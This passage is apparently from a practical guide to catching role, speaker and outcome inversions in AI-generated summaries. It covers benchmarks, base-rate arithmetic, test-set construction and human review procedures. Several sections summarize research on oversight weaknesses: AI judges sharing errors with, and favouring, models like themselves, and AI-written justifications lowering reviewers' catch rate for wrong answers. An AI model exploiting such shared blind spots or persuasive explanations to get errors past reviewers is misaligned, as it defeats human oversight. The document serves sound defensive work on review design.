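On six of the cleaned datasets, *InFi-Check* reports an average macro-F1 of 85.9 for GPT-5, the highest in its comparison. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. This score can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 75.3 because the measure, the labels and the selection of datasets all changed. But it suggests that GPT-5's poor result on InFi-Check-FG had much to do with having to name categories and follow a complicated answer format.

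*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, contains only difficult cases. It uses 66 passages whose summaries popular detectors disagreed about, with ten summaries of each, all by different models. Some of the passages came from a collection that includes deliberate traps, such as facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. A summary that confuses those two people would resemble the Overviews that confused James Keene with Larry Hall.

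FaithBench sorts errors by how much they matter to a reader. "Unwanted" errors contradict the passage or have no support, "benign" additions are true or sensible but absent from the passage, and "questionable" cases are open to dispute. It has no category for roles, speakers or stance. But the annotators marked the faulty words and usually explained why, so someone could go through those notes and count the inversions.

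The best detector in the original study, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 57.7 percent balanced accuracy. This doesn't estimate its accuracy on ordinary summaries, because the study used summaries on which detectors disagreed. When detectors disagree, some of them must be wrong, so selecting these summaries lowers their scores. Bao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on passages it had helped choose.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) left out the benign and questionable cases, which makes the task easier. The best detector without examples, o3-mini, scored 68.8 percent. When it was also shown people's annotations of the other nine summaries of the same passage, it scored 84.0 percent, catching 322 of 396 unwanted errors and passing 176 of 203 sound summaries. An organization that summarizes the same document many times could use this method,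 but people would first have to annotate several of the summaries.

Their comparison also shows how much a score depends on the material. With the same prompt, GPT-4o scored 85.1 percent on the summaries in RAGTruth and 62.5 percent on FaithBench. Neither FaithBench nor LLM-AggreFact reports inversions separately, so a high score on either is only weak evidence that a detector catches them. DIAL-SUMMER's scores for misattributed speakers are more specific, while LongNovel counts swaps and wrong names together.

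### When the label is wrong

A detector that disagrees with a benchmark's label is sometimes right. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the 235 CNN and Daily Mail summaries in QAGS and all 1,600 summaries in SummEval. Two of the researchers then re-judged cases where the label and the two models did not all agree. They covered all 41 such cases in QAGS and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

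When the two models agreed with each other but not with the label, the researchers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS (71 percent) and 55 of 63 from SummEval (87 percent). When only one model disagreed with the label, they sided with Gemini in 26 of 35 cases (74 percent) but with GPT-5 Mini in only 4 of 22 (18 percent).

Correcting the labels raised both models' accuracy. The SummEval figures assume that the 142 unexamined cases would have turned out like the 100 examined ones.

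| Model | QAGS: old labels, new labels | SummEval: old labels, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.0%, 90.2% | 88.7%, about 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7%, 96.2% | 86.9%, about 90.7% |

The new labels change the gaps between detectors as well as their scores. Gemini's lead on QAGS grew from less than two points to six, and GPT-5 Mini's lead on SummEval almost disappeared. A gap of a few points between two detectors on an old benchmark may therefore come from its labels. Relabeling would not necessarily raise every older score, because a weaker detector that made the same mistakes as the original annotators would lose points.

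The study probably overstates how often the models were right. The two researchers saw each model's verdict and explanation before they decided, and Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that this can influence the decision. If the two could not agree, a majority of five votes, including one from each model, settled the label. The researchers also did not review cases where both models agreed with the label, so mistakes shared by the models and the label remain. A fairer test would hide the source of each verdict and include some of those unanimous cases.

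### Twenty inversions in a thousand sentences

Even with perfect labels, a reviewer can't predict from balanced accuracy alone how many flags will be real, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of sentences that contain an inversion.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 sentences are inverted and a detector is right 90 percent of the time on both inverted and correct sentences. It catches 18 of the 20 inversions but also flags 98 of the 980 correct sentences. The reviewer receives 116 flags, and 18 of them, about 16 percent, mark actual inversions.

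In general, if *p* is the share of inverted sentences, *c* is the share of those the detector catches, and *f* is the share of correct sentences it flags, then:

> share of flags that are real = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

In this example, at least half of the flags would be real only if the detector raised no more than 18 false alarms in 980 correct sentences, a rate of 1.8 percent. Raising *c* from 90 to 100 percent would hardly help, since it would add only two real flags to the 116.

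The next table uses the same base rate with the error rates Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Sol and pplx on RAGTruth. The table is illustrative and shouldn't be read as a forecast, because those rates cover whole answers and every kind of unsupported claim.

| Detector | Inversions caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent on each class | 18 | 98 | 16% |
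| GPT-6 Sol's rates | 19 | 282 | 6% |
| pplx's rates | 14 | 31 | 30% |

A detector whose flags are mostly false can still be useful. In the first row, only two of the 884 unflagged sentences are inverted. The chance that an unflagged sentence is inverted is therefore about 0.2 percent, down from 2 percent before screening, and the reviewer has 116 sentences to read closely instead of 1,000.

*HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 1,161 genuine peer reviews of scientific papers, in which expert annotators had found 20 hallucinations. A version of Qwen3-32B trained for the task caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews in total, so only about 7 percent of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.7, used without such training, caught 17 and wrongly flagged only 0.3 percent of the sound reviews, or about three, so about 17 of its 20 flags were correct. Twenty hallucinations are too few to establish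 that the trained model catches more, but it clearly raised far more false alarms, with 252 compared to about three.

### Building a local test set

Published benchmarks use other people's documents and rarely isolate inversions, so an organization should test a detector on its own material. Natural inversions are too rare to supply enough cases, since at 20 per 1,000 sentences, collecting 100 would mean checking about 5,000 sentences. The procedure below uses planted pairs to measure how well a detector catches inversions, and ordinary summaries to measure false alarms.

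1. Choose documents like those the detector will check, and take one fact from each. For a role pair, pick an event in which either party could have acted. In about half of the cases, the less expected party should be the one who did it, because models tend to prefer the likely event.
2. Write a true summary sentence and change only what is needed to invert it. Then write a correct rewording and an inverted version of that rewording. For an outcome, the true sentences might be "The court did not accept the denial" and "The court rejected the denial".
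3. Put each sentence into a normal summary of the document, so that the detector faces its usual task. Check that the rest of the summary is accurate.
4. Have two people judge every sentence against the source without knowing which ones are inverted or what the detector decided. Repair or discard any sentence they can't agree on.
5. Label a sample of real summaries in the same way. Keep any inversions it contains as a separate set of natural errors, and use the correct sentences to measure false alarms.
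6. Set aside a fifth of the pairs for choosing the prompt and the score at which the detector raises a flag. Use the rest once, for the final test.

If a language model helps write the inversions, it should not be the model under test. InFi-Checker fell from 90 to 38 percent on entity errors, which is a good reason to use more than one writer.

The number of pairs depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a margin of error *m* at 95 percent confidence, and an expected share *p* of correct pairs, the usual approximation is:

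> n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

| Margin of error | Pairs needed if accuracy is unknown (p = 0.5) | Pairs needed if about 90% is likely |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 35 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 139 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 385 |

These numbers apply to each score separately, so measuring all four inversions to within 10 points takes 4 × 97 = 388 pairs in the final test, or 485 including the one-fifth set aside. A detector tends to get pairs from the same document right or wrong together, so the original pair and its rewording need separate tallies and do not count as two independent pairs. The approximation becomes unreliable when a detector makes almost no mistakes. If it gets all 97 pairs right, its true error rate could still be about 3 percent.

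Measuring the false alarm rate takes a larger sample because small differences matter more. If the expected rate is 2 percent, measuring it to within one percentage point takes about 750 correct sentences. Reviewers can label these fairly quickly, since most sentences in ordinary summaries are correct.

Comparing two detectors means running both on the same pairs and counting only the pairs that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If one detector is right on 12 of these and the other on 4, two equally good detectors would show a gap at least that large by chance about 8 percent of the time. The report on each detector should give the share of pairs it got right for each type of inversion, its misses and its false alarms, with the number of cases beside every percentage. The test is worth repeating whenever the detector, its prompt or the model that writes the summaries changes.

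## Arranging a review that catches inversions

Even a detector that does well on a team's own test pairs will miss some inversions and flag some correct sentences. A team that has to approve generated text therefore also has to decide which sentences to check, who settles a flag, and what that person sees first. One workable procedure is:

1. Mark the sentences in which an inversion would do harm.
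2. Run two automatic checks of different kinds on those sentences.
3. Send a sentence to a person if the checks disagree or both flag it. Send the most consequential sentences whatever the checks report.
4. Have that person answer three questions from the source before seeing the generated sentence: who did what to whom, who says so, and how did it end?
5. Compare the answers with the sentence, correct it if necessary, and record the result.

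### Choosing the sentences

A sentence needs checking if its roles or positions could plausibly be reversed and the error could harm someone. "Halden Properties sued the tenants' union" qualifies because either party could have sued, while "The dispute concerned deposits" does not. Attributed claims, decisions and people's positions also qualify, even in a subordinate clause such as "who had backed the rent cap".

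Reviewers rarely have time to check everything this carefully. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, had doctors validate AI summaries of medical notes. A typical summary had only 150 words and its source 300, but each took 10 to 25 minutes, including time spent checking links between the two texts and proposing corrections. At that rate, 100 summaries would take 17 to 42 hours.

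Choosing sentences at random saves time and is good enough for comparing two summarizers. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) found in *LongEval* that judging a random half of the clauses in long summaries ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as judging all of them. But a reviewer who reads a random half of the clauses will, on average, see only half of the inversions. It is better to choose sentences by the harm an inversion could cause, then check a small random sample of the rest to see whether the selection leaves out dangerous ones.

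### What two checks miss together

Suppose each of two checks misses 30 percent of inversions. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent. If they miss exactly the same inversions, both miss 30 percent and the extra check adds nothing. For two checks with the same miss rate *m*, the general formula is:

> share that both miss = m² + k × m × (1 − m)

Here *k* measures how far the two checks' errors overlap beyond chance, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With *k* at 0.5, the checks together miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5 percent.

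A second check also adds false alarms. The next table assumes 1,000 sentences, 20 of them inverted, and two checks that each flag 5 percent of correct sentences. It uses the same *k* for misses and false alarms.

| Rule for sending a sentence to a person | Inversions caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One check flags it | 14 | 49 |
| Either check flags it, independent errors | 18 | 96 |
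| Either check flags it, k = 0.5 | 16 | 72 |
| Either check flags it, identical errors | 14 | 49 |
| Both checks flag it, independent errors | 10 | 2 |

Requiring both flags nearly eliminates false alarms but misses half of the inversions, so it works well for choosing what to read first but is a poor basis for approving text.

Researchers call *k* error consistency. They calculate it by taking the share of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong, subtracting the share expected by chance, and dividing by the largest possible value of that difference. Correcting for chance matters because two independent models that are each 90 percent accurate will be both right or both wrong in 82 percent of cases.

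In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure to use the probabilities models assign to each answer and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 models' answers on two multiple-choice benchmarks, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. A judge from another company may therefore make the same mistakes as the model it reviews.

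Judges also favored models that made mistakes like their own. Across nine judges, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score averaged 0.84 and remained significant for every judge after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51 percent against 41). It is therefore risky to check a summary with a close relative of the model that wrote it.

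These results come from older models answering knowledge and reasoning questions, so they don't establish a value of *k* for inversions. A team can measure it by planting inversions in its own text. If two checks each miss 30 of 100 planted inversions, and 15 of those are the same ones, then *k* is (0.15 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.29.

Two checks work most safely together when they fail for different reasons. A program that compares semantic role labels can miss a swap in who sued whom if the text uses the noun "lawsuit" instead of a verb. A model judge may handle the noun but accept the swap because the swapped event is more likely. Pairing two prompts to the same model is less useful because both depend on the same reading of the source.

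### People miss different errors too

Human review also needs varied methods. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of finding errors in 96 AI summaries of short amateur stories. Three hired annotators judged every sentence, three of the researchers judged whole summaries and discussed them until they agreed, and three other hired readers judged each summary after seeing possible errors suggested by GPT-4. The researchers merged the results, removing false errors from the GPT-4 group, and counted 60 faulty summaries.

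| Method | Faulty summaries found, of 60 | Sound summaries flagged, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators, sentence by sentence | 35 | Not measured |
| Researchers, with discussion | 43 | Not measured |
| Readers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 |

False alarms are missing for two of the methods because the researchers accepted every error those methods found.

The annotators agreed almost perfectly (0.85 after correcting for chance), yet they missed 25 of the 60 faulty summaries. High agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence that they have found every error. The researchers found more, even though they had all agreed on only 46 percent of the labels before their discussion.

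Some of the errors that only one method caught were inversions. In one story the narrator, Jane, throws tracking devices out of a car window, but in the summary she forces Margot to do it. In another, a man turns the protagonist down and his husband insults her, but the summary attributes the insult to the man who turned her down. Only the readers with GPT-4's suggestions noticed that error. Errors that every method caught tended to concern a story's main events, while the others often concerned small details.

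These counts also allow a rough test of whether the annotators and researchers missed errors independently. The annotators missed 25 of the 60 faulty summaries and the researchers missed 17, so independent misses would leave about 7 summaries that both missed. The actual number was 6, which is encouraging but too favorable, because the 60 exclude any summary whose errors escaped all three methods.

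Dividing a summary into small units makes reviewers more consistent. Krishna and colleagues compared ratings of whole summaries with judgments of single clauses, using three annotators per summary. The typical spread between annotators fell from 18.5 points out of 100 to 6.8 for summaries of science fiction stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of biomedical papers. Consistent reviewers can still be wrong, as the *STORYSUMM* annotators showed, but if they flag a single clause, the next reader at least knows where to look. If a text is important enough for two reviewers, one could work clause by clause while the other judges the whole.

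### Answering from the source first

A reviewer can't answer "who did what to whom" from the source without knowing which events matter, and the generated sentence would give away its own version of them. A colleague or a program therefore has to prepare a sheet of neutral questions. For the court story, the completed sheet might look like this:

| Question | Answer from the source | Generated sentence, uncovered afterward |
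|---|---|---|
| Who sued whom? | The union sued Halden | "Halden Properties sued the tenants' union." |
| Who denied owing deposits? | Halden | "The union denied owing any deposits." |
| What did the court do with the denial? | Did not accept it | "The court accepted the denial." |
| Who took which side on the rent cap? | Ruiz, against | "Councillor Ruiz, who had backed the rent cap, criticised the ruling." |

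The reviewer writes down each answer with the source words that support it, and only then uncovers the sentence. The written answers make the mismatches in all four rows easy to see. The reviewer may answer "not stated", as in the blind comparison of positions.

No study appears to have tested this exact order on inversions. The closest evidence comes from *First Impressions*, in which Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied opinions of products. They made opposite versions of Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews, so that a camera described as easy to use became difficult to use. Each of the 278 participants saw four products, with either the summary or a set of real reviews first, and rated each product after every step.

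The study's statistical model implies that a summary moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points toward its verdict on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. This supports reading the source first, but the participants were giving opinions and were not asked to find errors.

Two other findings suggest the same. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. In *LongEval*, almost all the annotators who answered a questionnaire said they needed to read the whole source before judging a summary.

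Answering first takes longer than comparing the text with its source side by side, so it makes sense to reserve it for flagged and high-stakes sentences. A team can test whether the extra time is worthwhile by planting errors and having reviewers check a random half by answering first and the rest side by side.

### Links to the source

Links from each summary sentence to its source passage reduce searching. Whether they also improve accuracy depends on the reader and the document.

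Kambhamettu and colleagues linked phrases in AI summaries to the matching words in medical notes, so that pointing at a phrase highlighted those words. Twenty people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family council, answered questions about notes whose summaries contained real errors made by GPT-4. They answered 70 percent correctly with the links, in an average of 1.8 minutes, and 12.5 percent without them, in an average of 2.9 minutes. Their confidence did not differ measurably between the two conditions.

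Krishna and colleagues found no such benefit. They altered 50 clauses in summaries of long stories by changing a name or adding or removing a negation, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Experienced annotators were 93 percent accurate without highlighted source passages and 92 percent accurate with them, whether the highlights were automatic or chosen by the researchers. Their high accuracy without help left little room for improvement. The medical readers, by contrast, faced deliberately tricky questions and short notes full of unfamiliar terms.

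One annotator complained that the highlights and the summary often confused similar objects from different parts of the source, especially when pronouns were involved. A link to the wrong "he" could make a summary that swaps two claimants look well supported. In *Traceable Text*, 129 of 159 automatic links were completely correct and 12 were wrong.

Showing reviewers several source passages for each summary sentence helps them check it. In *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025), analysts judged whether automatically chosen source sentences supported a summary sentence. Three candidate sentences gave better support than one candidate shown with its neighbors. A summary sentence may combine facts from separate parts of the source, such as a lawsuit and a denial, and a single passage can then support only part of it.

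None of this helps if nobody opens the links. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people question a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random pages from other people's questions. They checked the citations, by hovering over them to see the web address, in only 193 of 1,976 answers. A review form should therefore require reviewers to quote the supporting words, because they can tick a box marked "source checked" without reading anything.

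### Critiques, explanations and verdicts

A model can also point out possible errors to a reviewer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test at OpenAI in which people looked for flaws in summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer text. Some saw eight critiques written by a model, and others worked without help.

With critiques, reviewers listed about 50 percent more flaws in roughly the same time. When a person had planted a misleading flaw in a summary, reviewers found it 45 percent of the time with critiques and 27 percent without. The share of their criticisms that the summary's author considered valid hardly changed, at 71 and 73 percent. Most of the additional flaws were minor or concerned missing content, so the experiment provides little evidence about swapped roles.

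Later studies had mixed results. Jain and colleagues note that a 2024 successor, CriticGPT, beat individual people at finding flaws, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. In *STORYSUMM*, GPT-4's suggestions exposed the most faulty summaries but also misled readers. In one story, a woman curses the narrator's father through his child, who says the curse fell on her too. The summary correctly called the child a victim, but GPT-4 suggested that this was an error, and readers agreed.

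Explanations that defend an answer are more dangerous. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge AI answers about three science articles. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. Each person saw the full article, three passages found by a search program, or an AI-written explanation. The same model wrote the answers and the explanations, although the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer.

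| Help given | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Seconds per correct judgment | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 45.8 | 4.1 |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 64.7% | 33.0 | 4.2 |
| Explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 25.4 | 4.2 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, but the kinds of mistakes people made differed greatly. With 30 percent of answers wrong, the averages imply that people caught about 74 percent of the wrong answers using the full article, 81 percent using passages, and only 41 percent using explanations. Their confidence was almost the same in all three groups. The researchers had prompted the model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. For answers that combined several facts, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with explanations.

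Jain and colleagues tried combining human and model judgments. Their model checked 1,918 AI-written sentences against web sources and was right 87.7 percent of the time, while individual people averaged 75.1 percent. They ran the model up to 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as its confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, a majority vote of people was right 71.3 percent of the time and the model 60.5 percent. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, and also giving those people the model's search results and quoted evidence raised it to 91.3 percent.

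Showing people the evidence helped when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict made people significantly less accurate on sentences where the model was wrong. A reviewer looking for inversions should therefore see the relevant source passages at the start and the checks' verdicts only after writing an answer. If the answer and a verdict conflict, the reviewer can go back to the source.

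The benefit of assistance can also disappear. In a later round, when the group had more practice, people working alone were 82.7 percent accurate on all sentences. Evidence no longer helped them with the low-confidence ones, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Help that works for new reviewers needs to be tested again once they have experience.

### Cost, false alarms and experts

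The time per flag depends on how well the reviewer knows the document. In *LongEval*, annotators without highlights took a median of 41 seconds per clause overall, but 116 seconds for each of the first five. At 41 seconds each, reading the 114 flags from two independent checks in the earlier table would take about 80 minutes, compared with more than 11 hours for all 1,000 sentences. If the flags came from many different documents, reading them could take more than twice as long, so grouping them by document can save time.

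Only about one in six of those 114 flags would be real. Reviewers who keep seeing false alarms may start dismissing flags without reading the source, though none of these studies followed people through weeks of such work. A team can watch for this by adding known inversions to the queue and tracking how many each reviewer catches, as long as it removes them before publication. If most false alarms come from one harmless pattern, such as "rejected" in place of "did not accept", adjusting the check is better than asking reviewers to be patient.

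The choice of reviewers also matters. When Subbiah and colleagues had different groups judge the same summaries, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk passed 97 percent, freelancers from Upwork passed 64 percent, and the researchers passed 45 percent. Careful general readers can check a sentence like "The court did not accept the denial". A review needs a subject expert when the plain words of the source don't answer the three questions. In an appeal, for instance, "the respondent" may be the party who originally sued, and a court may affirm one part of a decision and reverse another.

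Expertise can also affect whether a reviewer thinks a passage supports a summary. In the study by B and colleagues, cybersecurity experts were more likely than general analysts to judge that source passages fully supported the summary. The experts may have recognized equivalent technical terms or filled gaps from their own knowledge, but the results don't show which. An expert should therefore quote the supporting words like any other reviewer, and should send the sentence to a second expert if the answer depends on something the source leaves out.

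### Recording the result

For each sentence, the record should include the verdicts from both checks, the reviewer's answer and supporting quotation, the final label and the time taken. These entries can be used to recalculate *k* and the false-alarm rate on real documents.

Two independent checks also let reviewers estimate how many inversions both missed. If one check finds *a* confirmed inversions, the other finds *b*, and *c* appear in both lists, the total is about *a* × *b* / *c*. With 14 in each list and 10 in both, the estimate is 14 × 14 / 10, or about 20. The lists contain 18 different inversions, so about two are probably still missing.

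This estimate is too low when the checks share blind spots. If both found the same 14 inversions, the estimate would be 14 even if they had missed six more. Detecting such misses requires a person to read a random sample of the sentences that both checks passed. If the reviewer finds no inversions in 300 sentences, the rate among all passed sentences is probably below 1 percent, provided the reviewer would have noticed one.
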